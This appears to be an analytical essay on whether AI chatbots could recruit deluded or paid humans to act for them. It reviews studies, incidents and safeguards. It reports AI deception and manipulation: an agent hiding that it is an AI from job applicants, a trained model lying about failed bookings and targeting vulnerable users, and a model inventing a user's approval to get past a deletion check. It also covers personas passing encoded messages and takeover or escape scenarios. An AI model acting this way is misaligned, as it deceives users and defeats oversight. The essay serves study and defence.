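An AI that can pay people doesn't need them to believe in it. On RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) can advertise jobs, choose workers and pay them. More than 776,000 people have signed up, according to company figures cited in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

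There is much less work than that suggests. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 listings visible on 20 February. Just under a third had come through channels intended for software, and the median pay was $25 per worker. The listings offered 12,049 places, since one listing can seek hundreds of people. Very few of these places were filled. Mehta and Deshkumar give the share as 0.8 per cent, although their count of 295 filled places would make it 2.4 per cent.

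By the end of May, RentAHuman had grown but still wasn't busy. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 task listings. At most a handful came from other sites, and two rival sites were almost empty. Nearly half of the listings required some action in the physical world, and more than half had already been cancelled. The sites' labels linked 72 listings to an agent or bot, under only 20 different names.

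Much of the work also looks like publicity. Futurism's *Liberation Day* found that the typical job was to hold up a sign in public, often saying that an AI had hired the person holding it. The company's profile at Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, mentions more practical uses, such as collecting data for robotics companies and helping to run an AI-managed laundromat.

People can also use the software channels, so not all of those listings came from an AI acting by itself, but at least some appear to have. An account called Clawdia wanted someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining, "I need a body," and received 31 applications. Gemini, by contrast, allegedly sent Gavalas to intercept a truck to get its body.

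Workers usually couldn't tell who was hiring them. In February the site's data listed the requester as human for 300 of the 303 listings, including every listing posted through the software channels. Some applicants were also willing to consider dubious work. A listing for creating email accounts in bulk attracted 87 applications, and one seeking help with login security codes attracted 79. These applicants might not have gone on to do the work, but they didn't need to be deluded to apply. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) rightly warns against generalising from one young website, but at the median price, eight errands would cost an AI only $200.

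AI agents have also hired staff for longer jobs. An agent called Luna runs a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI behaves in business. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna advertised on an ordinary jobs website, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after one call of five to fifteen minutes. Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, because it expected that disclosure to put good applicants off. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so they were not relying on an AI alone.

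Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was not a good manager. It forgot its own attendance policy while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It gave warnings and arranged extra training for months, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy. It also tried to hire a painter who lived in Afghanistan. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, admits that a vending machine suits the company's agents better than a shop or café. Newer models may do better, but an agent that has trouble managing a shop assistant would have more trouble managing someone with delusions.

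Ordinary workers can also help with a harmful plan without knowing it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent that hires people gains the physical abilities of everyone it hires, while responsibility becomes hard to assign. Each worker may see only a harmless job, but this approach works only for jobs that look harmless. A courier who opens the parcel, or reads about the result in the news, has no reason to stay loyal to a customer they have never met.

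### What delusion would add

Sincere supporters of AI rights are a third alternative. They need no payment, and an AI wouldn't have to deceive them if it wanted something they already favoured, such as not being retired. Some have useful jobs and skills, and they can be persistent, as the campaign for GPT-4o showed. But most would presumably stop helping if they learned that the AI meant to harm people. A few may care more about one chatbot than about any principle, and might support whatever it wanted. They would belong to the susceptible tail even if they had no false beliefs.

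The main advantage of a deluded helper is that they may do something a paid worker or a principled supporter would refuse, because a false belief can make an obviously harmful act seem necessary or even kind. A courier paid $25 is unlikely to agree to destroy a truck and leave no witnesses. Gavalas allegedly set out to do this because he believed he was rescuing his wife.

Deluded helpers also work for free. Luna could hire staff because Andon Labs had given it $100,000 and a company card, but an AI acting against its developer's wishes might have no money. It would then depend on unpaid helpers, and perhaps on their savings and bank accounts. Free help would matter less if the AI could earn money online or persuade one person to lend it an account.

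For posting, errands and most skilled work, an AI with some money or a cause that people share could usually find better help than deluded users. Delusion would help the AI most with plainly harmful tasks. But if people respond to an AI's requests as they do to command hallucinations, they are most likely to resist the harmful ones, and those who accept them may be too ill to carry them out unnoticed.

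An important exception would be someone with a sensitive job who had become convinced over several weeks that a chatbot deserved their help, but who still went to work every day. They would have the access and competence that most deluded people lack, and their motive would be harder to detect than a bribe. Such people would be rare because few people hold sensitive jobs, and no published case seems to involve anyone like this.

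## Is a chatbot that drifts with its user recruiting them?

The tail argument assumes an AI that has some use for the people it convinces, but the spirals of 2025 can be explained without such an AI. A chatbot that agrees with its user, and then stays consistent with what it has already written, can help lead that user deep into delusion without pursuing any goal through them. This undirected drift differs from goal-directed recruitment, in which an AI selects and steers users because their actions serve its goal.

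The user might not notice the difference between drift and recruitment, but it matters a great deal to everyone else. Drifting conversations send people in unrelated directions. Millar applied to the Vatican and Brooks wrote to the National Security Agency, and their actions did not advance any common goal. A thousand people working on one plan for one AI would be much more dangerous, even if each did less.

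### What recruitment would require

An AI that recruits human agents needs a goal that lasts beyond one conversation. Chatbots don't automatically have one, because their conversations normally run separately. The copy of ChatGPT that talked to Brooks had no record of what other copies were telling other people. A shared goal would have to come from training, which shapes every copy, or from a memory that all copies could read.

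The AI must also select suitable users. It needn't compare them side by side, because treating one kind of user differently in each separate conversation would have the same effect. Its requests must then serve the goal, and it must check whether the person did the task and change the plan if they failed.

| Requirement | Brooks | Gavalas, as alleged | Spiral personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal that persists across conversations | No sign | Only the persona's wish for a body, within the story | Perhaps survival, which users carry over in saved files |
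| Selection of suitable users | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| Requests that serve the goal | Requests, but no goal they would serve | Only within the story | Yes, if survival is a goal |
| Follow-up | Yes, within the conversation | Yes, a second mission | Yes, sometimes for months |

Gemini's alleged missions look the most like recruitment, since an AI might well want a body. But an AI that was trying to get a robot would have sent Gavalas somewhere that had one. An imaginary truck fits a spy story, but it couldn't help an AI get a robot. Brooks's letters are even harder to explain as recruitment, because a model with a secret aim would have little reason to draw a security agency's attention to its conversations.

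None of the cases shows a chatbot selecting its user. Brooks, Tan and Gavalas went to the chatbot for their own reasons, and nobody has shown that it treated them differently because of what they could do for it.

### Are spiral personas friends, parasites or foes?

Text can spread as if someone intended it to, even when no one does, as in Douglas's comparison with parasites. After many rounds of copying, the surviving texts would seem to have a goal, suitable users and a steady stream of requests.

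Such a text would still be poorly suited to recruiting people for anything besides spreading it. Copying favours whatever gets a text copied, so it would not favour a request to open a locked door or move money unless granting the request also helped to spread the text.

Lopez is less sure that nothing is behind the texts. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* sets out several readings of spiral personas, which may each be partly true:

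- **Friends.** The personas want what they say they want, which is mostly company, continuity, rights and a purpose. Lopez's reasoning is that a model trained to predict what people write may end up representing a writer's goals and feelings in detail. The character it produces might then write for much the same reasons as a person in its position.
- **Unintended parasites.** The models have stumbled on a set of ideas that happens to perpetuate itself, often with the help of users who were hoping for something of the kind.
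- **Deliberate parasites.** The personas spread themselves on purpose. Lopez thinks this would be one of the clearest signs of what AIs want, and that they might stop if people offered them something better, such as computing time of their own.
- **Foes.** The personas are making a first, clumsy attempt at a takeover. Since they can't yet succeed, they gather followers, try out hidden channels and leave plans for later models to find in their training data.

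Lopez thinks the most likely explanation is mostly unintended parasitism by human-like personas that usually mean no harm. The lack of intent seems right, since Lopez found the personas' plans for replacing civilisation silly, with little attempt at realism. However, the personas did gather followers, exchange encoded messages and write manifestos for future models, which could suggest hostility.

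People with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes. This is the evidence for deliberate parasites, but it could also have happened because they were all using the same model. Lopez was also struck by how much the personas wrote to each other about the Spiral, and concluded that they really cared about it. But two copies of a model given a page about spirals will probably keep writing about them whether or not they care about anything.

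A friendly persona that asked its user to campaign for its survival would be recruiting them if a goal lay behind the request, because recruitment doesn't require malice. The texts alone aren't enough to tell what lay behind such a request, since a friendly, a parasitic and a hostile persona could all make it.

Lopez also believes that any goals belong to the persona and not to the underlying model. If so, the tail argument is much weaker, because it assumes one AI can choose among hundreds of millions of users, and a persona usually has only one user. Personas would have to find each other and agree on a plan before the large number of users helped them, and they currently rely on their users to carry most of their messages.

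### A model that learned to pick out vulnerable users

Training can produce selection without anyone intending it. The best-known demonstration is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

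The simulated users had four kinds of conversation with the model: they wanted encouragement for a harmful habit in therapy-style chats, asked for help with a booking that then failed without their seeing it, asked for advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked for an opinion on politics. At first, every simulated user gave ratings that the model could exploit, and the model learned to do so in only a few rounds. It encouraged the habits, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, and agreed with extreme political views.

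The conversations about trying something harmful come closest to recruitment, because the simulated users acted. Those who took the harmful step had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot higher afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users took the step. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup was unrealistic.

Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging a bad habit, so the researchers also repeated the therapy chats with a mix of users in which only some were exploitable. Background information implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else proper advice.

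Suppose 2 users in 100 reward encouragement and the other 98 reward sound advice. A chatbot that encourages everyone pleases 2 of them, and one that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100. That is a gain of only 2 users over giving everyone sound advice, but it was enough for training to produce a chatbot that treats the two groups differently.

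This meets the selection requirement, and nobody had programmed the model to do it. It falls short of recruitment because the only reward was a rating after one or two exchanges. The model had no project to continue with the next user, and exploitable users gave it approval but didn't act as its agents. Training a model on sales or donations might similarly produce one that singles out people who are easily persuaded to spend or give money, but the experiment didn't test that.

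### Two remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the behaviour in the therapy chats. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so it looked safer than it was.

The other remedy used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

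Standard tests for sycophancy and offensive language often failed to reveal the problem, even when every user in training was exploitable. When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. These tests mostly measure how a model treats typical users, and this model treated them well.

The researchers also let a trained model write private notes before it replied. The notes nearly always contained a justification of the harmful encouragement as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its replies, so the notes don't establish intent, even though they sound like it. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from them.

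Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. But the experiment involved no real people, and when the researchers tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became too unstable for them to observe any further increase in harm. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a model might learn to do over the hundreds of exchanges in a spiral.

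### What followed

Five months after the experiment appeared, OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o update that it had trained partly on real users' clicks. Nobody has shown that the update singled out vulnerable users.

Other developers have run into similar trouble. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on the development of a chatbot already in public use, reports that people tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. A model trained directly on those clicks can therefore learn to flatter. The team stopped training on them directly but still uses them to help rank candidate replies. According to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), a 2025 system that learned to predict users' positive reactions did better with live users, but its developers had to stop it from favoring those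 reactions over helpfulness and safety.

In the 2024 experiment, background information revealed what users wanted, but real users often don't say what they want. The most informative follow-up, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (November 2026), examined what a model learns when users don't reveal whether they want validation. Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in conversations with simulated users and rewarded it according to how the users felt at the end. The share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong ranged from zero to half.

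The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half the writers to be at fault. The original model cleared about 34 per cent of these writers of blame. That share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers among the training users, and stayed about the same when there were none.

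The model had become more likely to take anyone's side, rather than worse at telling who was at fault, since it also cleared more of the people who were blameless. Asking for honesty hardly helped. The share of at-fault writers it cleared rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't.

When the model had access to the users' goals during training, it instead sided with validation-seekers at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault. It also became stricter than the original model with at-fault writers who had other goals. So the same training can change how a model treats everyone or teach it to target a few users, depending on what information it has.

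That affects whether average persuadability matters. If the model becomes more agreeable to everyone, tests on ordinary people should show the change, and a worse average would suggest worse outcomes for the most susceptible users too. If it learns to target vulnerable users, it may treat them much worse while the average barely changes. Long conversations probably make targeting easier, because someone who confides in a chatbot every night for a month reveals much more about what they want to hear than they would in a first message. In Zhang and colleagues' training data, opening messages predicted the user's goal only slightly better than chance.

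It is unclear what kind of clue a model needs to learn to target some users and not others. Williams and colleagues found that the exact difference between the two groups of users didn't matter. When Zhang and colleagues marked the groups with a meaningless label, the model did not learn to target. However, they ran this test only once, and the training also went differently in other ways. Both experiments used simulated users, so neither shows how often commercial chatbots target users this way.

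### Misaligned without a plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect advanced AI to pursue goals that nobody intended, but in August 2025 they wrote that the models involved in delusional spirals "don't appear to be strategic" about causing psychosis. Their example is a hedge fund manager who has fallen under ChatGPT's influence. A model trying to cause as much psychosis as possible could urge him to pay lots of vulnerable people to talk to ChatGPT, but ChatGPT just keeps encouraging whoever is talking to it.

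Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless count the cases as evidence of misalignment, which is AI behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. They compare the models to a man called John. He agrees that it is wrong to flatter someone on the verge of psychosis, and can explain why, but he keeps telling such friends that they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, nobody should give John much power, even if those friends would have fallen ill anyway and he is pleasant to everyone else. They add that the models' behaviour continued for months while companies were trying to stop it.

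The comparison assumes that the model recognises what is happening, as John does when he knows his friend is on the verge of psychosis. A chatbot may answer a general question about delusions correctly but fail to apply that answer two hundred messages into a discussion of mathematics, particularly when the text it is continuing includes its own earlier praise. Gemini dismissed Brooks's theory when he described it neutrally, but had praised it when he presented it differently. That looks at least as much like a failure to recognise what was happening as like indifference.

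The behaviour may also be less strange than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They take it as a sign of weird, alien drives, and say that developers don't get what they train for. But a company that makes the mistake of rewarding replies that users like should more or less expect a flattering chatbot.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found less sycophancy, escalation and reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o when researchers tested both through the ordinary chat interface, though even updated models still showed substantial levels of such behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that companies would eventually suppress the visible symptoms without curing the cause. Someone who thinks the cause is ordinary flattery would expect much the same improvement, so the finding neither refutes nor supports their view. The spirals are good evidence that companies have imperfect control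 over their models, but much weaker evidence that the models want something from their users.

### Will models try to persuade people of harmful things?

Whether a model would try to persuade people matters for recruitment, as does whether it would succeed. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models try. It counts a message as an attempt if the message appears to aim at shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, even if it fails.

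The test has 600 claims in six categories, which range from harmless facts to serious crimes. The researchers instruct a model to persuade a user of one claim. A second model plays the user, who starts out almost certain the claim is false, and a third judges whether each of the first model's messages is an attempt to persuade. The category closest to recruiting a human agent is undermining control, which includes persuading the user to give the AI full access to a computer system.

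*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) found that most models attempted persuasion when researchers asked them to, even for many of the serious crimes. Claude Opus 4 was one of the more cautious models, but it still attempted persuasion in about 30 per cent of the worst cases. By February 2026 the behaviour of different companies' models had diverged. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion in the worst category, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90 per cent of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25 per cent on its high one.

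Results were less reassuring for conspiracy theories and undermining control, where GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 per cent of requests. Earlier models had refused almost none, though. These results are ten months old, and newer models may behave differently.

In all of these tests, the person who wrote the instruction set the goal. A model that obeys could help a human recruiter, but its obedience doesn't show that it would recruit anyone for itself. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing that by removing the instruction to persuade. They used the same small Qwen model as Zhang and colleagues and looked at its first reply to a simulated user who rejected the claim.

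| Category | Original model | After training on harmless persuasion | After training on "evil" replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Undermining control | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The middle column is the most worrying because the researchers trained that version only on arguments about harmless subjects, after removing the deliberately deceptive ones. A company that trains its chatbot to be better at selling shoes might therefore also make it somewhat more willing to argue for things nobody intended. Adjusting the model's internal workings to make it act evil or sycophantic, without further training, did not reliably have this effect.

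Even so, the model took a position on a subject the researchers had given it. It did not choose a cause and raise it with user after user. The model was also small by current standards, and the test covered a single reply.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, but told it not to deceive people. In conversations about public policy, 8.8 per cent of its replies still contained at least one manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt. When the researchers told it to use such tactics, the figure rose to 30.3 per cent. This did not make it significantly more persuasive on public policy, and across the study, the frequency of such tactics did not consistently predict success. A model could therefore recruit people effectively without sounding manipulative.

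### What monitoring has found

Companies can also look for goals that they didn't give their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports what Anthropic found when it monitored the model's use inside the company. The model worked around a restriction in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its outputs. In one case, a safety check required the user's approval before a deletion, and the model made up a quotation from the user. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own, and found no long-term strategic deception.

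This is some of the best evidence against recruitment in current models, but it comes from Anthropic's own checks and mostly concerns work at an AI company, which is very different from how someone in a spiral uses a chatbot. Anthropic also says that its behavioural audit barely covers very long tasks. It reports that the model was unusually good at completing hidden side tasks in some tests, which it considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A separate test of running influence campaigns was inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

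Rare behaviour is especially hard to rule out. Suppose a model tried to recruit someone in one conversation in a million. A company that checked 50,000 ordinary conversations would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding an attempt. Tests that give the model an opportunity to recruit should do better, provided the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with real users.

### Is drift evidence about recruitment?

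Spirals can happen even when the chatbot has no goals of its own, so they are very weak evidence that any AI is recruiting people. They do show that a chatbot can influence some people very strongly, which would matter if an AI ever tried to recruit them.

Recruitment also requires control over who is influenced and what they are led to do. In a spiral, much of the direction comes from the user, as it did with Brooks's curiosity about pi and Tan's interest in moral philosophy. ChatGPT contributed a great deal in both cases, but nobody knows whether it could have persuaded Brooks to spend those three weeks on something that didn't interest him.

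In persuasion trials, researchers choose a direction and models do move people that way, but the effects are modest. The participants are also mostly ordinary people in short conversations. Drift has changed a few people a great deal, but nobody chose the direction. Recruiting someone would require a large change in a chosen direction, and neither kind of evidence shows that a model can produce one.

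Drift could still make recruitment easier. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how agreeable replies could encourage a user to return and reveal increasingly sensitive worries. If the chatbot then used those worries to narrow the user's choices to suit a hidden objective, its sycophancy would have helped it manipulate the user. The article presents this as a possibility to test and says that the studies it cites do not establish the whole process.

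### How to tell them apart

Several observations would help to distinguish the two:

| What to look at | Undirected drift predicts | Recruitment predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Where the project comes from | The user's own interests and fears | The chatbot brings up a task unrelated to them |
| Whether the task is possible | Often not, as with an imaginary truck | Usually, because the AI needs the result |
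| Requests to different users | Similar themes, but no joint result | Tasks that fit together, though the users have never met |
| Treatment of useful people | No better or worse than for others who talk the same way | More effort on people with the right skills or access |
| New conversations | The project returns when the user or saved memory brings it up | The chatbot returns to it unprompted and asks for results |
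| Users who can't help | The chatbot carries on as before | The chatbot loses interest or asks for something else |

No single row would be enough to show recruitment. A chatbot with a long memory might ask about an old project because the project is in its notes, and many users might receive similar requests because they are all talking to the same model. Secrecy is also weak evidence, since a chatbot playing a spy will tell its user to trust no one. Tasks that fit together would be much harder to explain as drift, but finding them would require access to many users' conversations, which usually only the company has.

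Whether a chatbot treats useful people differently is easier to test. Williams and colleagues compared a model's replies to two users who differed only in character. Researchers could do the same with occupation by giving a chatbot two equally lonely and trusting simulated users, one who secures an AI company's computers and one who does similar work for a supermarket. Both would talk about computers in the same way, so their vocabulary could not explain any difference in treatment. If the chatbot repeatedly tried harder to win over the first user, and asked for things that would help it escape control, drift would be a poor explanation. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

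## Can safeguards keep susceptible users from being used?

The safeguards that companies have added since the first reported spirals target flattering chatbots and dangerous users. Some work fairly well when a conversation drifts into delusion without the AI deliberately steering it there, but most would only by luck catch an AI that was deliberately recruiting human agents.

### Training chatbots not to reinforce delusions

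In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had retrained GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing good replies and rating the model's replies. The new version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 92 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, according to automated scoring, up from 27 per cent for the previous version.

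OpenAI's automated scoring would mean almost nine-tenths fewer bad replies. When clinicians judged replies to difficult mental health conversations, they found only 39 per cent fewer bad ones from the newer model than from GPT-4o. The two comparisons use different older models, so they don't contradict each other. But OpenAI wrote the rules for a good reply, trained the model to follow them and scored it against them, so the automated figure partly measures how well the model learned those rules. The clinicians' figure is probably the better guide, even though the clinicians agreed with one another about only 71 to 77 per cent of replies. OpenAI chose hard cases, so neither figure gives the failure rate in everyday use.

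### Replaying real spirals

Outside researchers have since tested newer models on real conversations from people who spiralled. *DelusionEval* uses 589 different conversation histories from 18 of the people whose logs Moore and colleagues had studied. Some histories test more than one behaviour, which brings the total to 677. Each is up to 20 messages long. After each user message, the tested model receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judges whether the reply shows a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. The test discards the reply and moves on to the user's next real message, so the tested model never affects the rest of the conversation.

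The table gives the share of replies that showed each behaviour. In the last two columns, which cover conversations where the user had expressed violent or suicidal thoughts, a higher figure is better.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Discouraged violence | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 85% | 81% | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, answering again | 37% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
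| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 14% | 51% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 27% | 16% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 50% | 15% | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 66% | 21% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (downloadable) | 20% | 24% | 5% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (downloadable) | 9% | 11% | 4% | 6% |

The original replies are a misleading baseline, because the researchers picked histories in which the chatbot had shown the behaviour. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often when it answered the same messages again. The test also leaves out saved memory and ChatGPT's system prompt, which may have made the original conversations worse. GPT-4o's new replies are a fairer comparison, and GPT-5.4 still does far better. OpenAI and Google helped to fund the work, and an OpenAI model did the judging, but bias seems unlikely to explain a drop from 37 per cent to 1 per cent. Training can apparently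 come close to eliminating one of the worst behaviours.

But newer models are not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions in 62 per cent of its replies, compared with 48 per cent for its predecessor. Letting a model reason for longer before answering made little difference. Bad replies from the larger Qwen model often came with written reasoning that justified them as role-play or creative writing. In one case, the reasoning was that the model shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but could be alive within the story. Google has described Gemini's conversations with Gavalas in similar terms.

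A chatbot can also avoid doing harm without doing much to prevent it. GPT-5.4 never encouraged or helped with self-harm in this test, but it failed to discourage it in 30 per cent of its replies. That rose to 41 per cent when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. OpenAI had reported in 2025 that its models stayed over 95 per cent reliable in long conversations, but its example was a test of requests for self-harm instructions. Refusing such a request is probably easier than noticing that someone needs help hundreds of messages into a friendly conversation. The smaller Qwen model rarely endorsed delusions, but it almost never discouraged violence or self-harm either.

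Eighteen people are a small sample, and all the tested models date from spring 2026 or earlier. The method may also underrate the safety of some models, since a safer chatbot might never have let the conversation get that far.

### Flags, reviewers and the police

Companies also watch for dangerous conversations. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems scan users' messages and activity for signs of rule-breaking. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context and may dismiss the flag, ban the account or refer the case for closer investigation. If they find an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

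Safeguards can work when a user makes explicit threats. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report based on a story in the German newspaper Bild, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT that he meant to kidnap and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's software flagged the messages, an employee read them, and the company told the FBI. A court later sentenced the man to eight years' probation.

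Someone who is deluded but threatens nobody is much less likely to have their chats reviewed by a human. ARY News' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) reports on a lawsuit by Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder. He alleges that GPT-4o validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ, and that OpenAI never flagged his manic chats for human review even though he had repeatedly mentioned his medication. He later survived a suicide attempt. OpenAI did not immediately comment on the suit, but it has said that it trains its models to direct people who talk of harming themselves towards help. Flagging doesn't guarantee action either, since Google's systems allegedly attached 38 flags to Gavalas's account without restricting it.

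Alerts to relatives have also had problems. Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families, tested the teenage version of ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after its launch in August 2026. Raj reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* that several weeks of mental health tests produced only four alerts to parents, some days late. Clinicians had identified 201 prompts that called for crisis resources, and after the launch about a quarter of the replies to these offered no medical resource. Detection of psychosis and mania also fell short of the testers' 95 per cent standard. OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). That might explain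 the missing alerts, but it would not explain why so many replies offered no medical resource.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, eight months before Jesse Van Rootselaar's attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police over her descriptions of gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The company banned her account but did not report it because it saw no imminent and credible risk. It told CityNews that it avoids reporting people too readily because of privacy and because an unannounced police visit can be distressing (*Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026).

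After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, admitted in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company discovered this account only after her name became public, despite having a system to catch banned users who return. An American journalist who has read much of both accounts found long violent fantasies in them. As of late September, OpenAI had not told him whether its systems ever flagged the second account, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*. The German broadcaster DW reported that Sam Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

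O'Leary wrote that OpenAI now uses looser criteria for reporting users. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can report them, and it would report the 2025 account if it found the account today. It is uncertain whether a report would have saved anyone, because the police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns.

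Looser criteria also mean reporting more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose that 1 in 10 million of 800 million users is planning a serious attack, which is 80 people. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 other users would produce 72 correct flags and about 80,000 false ones. Reviewers could dismiss most of the false flags, but they would have to read tens of thousands of people's private conversations. If they mistakenly reported 1 per cent of the wrongly flagged users, the police would visit about 800 innocent people. These figures are invented, but any search for something so rare will have this problem.

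In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), written soon after the shooting, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist argues against a lower threshold. He warns that the same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, since technology companies handle almost everything people write. He would instead require companies to publish their reporting criteria and the number of reports they make each year. He also thinks OpenAI deserves some credit for noticing and discussing the account, though in hindsight he thinks a report would have been better than a ban.

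Some of the information he asked for is now coming out. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and it plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). But the company gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether 200 is a rise (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). One possible comparison is with OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, which lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of the year. If the third quarter was typical, OpenAI now makes referrals to law enforcement more often than governments request the content of users' accounts.

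In October the company also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation automatically if a user seems fixated on violence. It may pause the account if this happens several times. These measures intrude less on privacy than a police report, and a pause might give someone time to sleep or talk to a friend, but they would not help with an errand that sounds harmless.

### Laws and lawsuits

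American states have so far relied mostly on laws written before chatbots existed. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of states and territories, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). They asked for safety tests, warnings to users, outside audits and plans for recalling harmful models, according to Inside Investigator. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) explains that the attorneys general treat sycophantic and delusional replies as "dark patterns", or manipulative design, and argue that companies already have a duty to warn of risks and not to sell defective products. The attorneys general also note that encouraging someone to commit a crime is itself a crime in many states. Of these laws, that one comes closest to covering a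 chatbot that gives its user a mission, but a court would first have to decide who did the encouraging.

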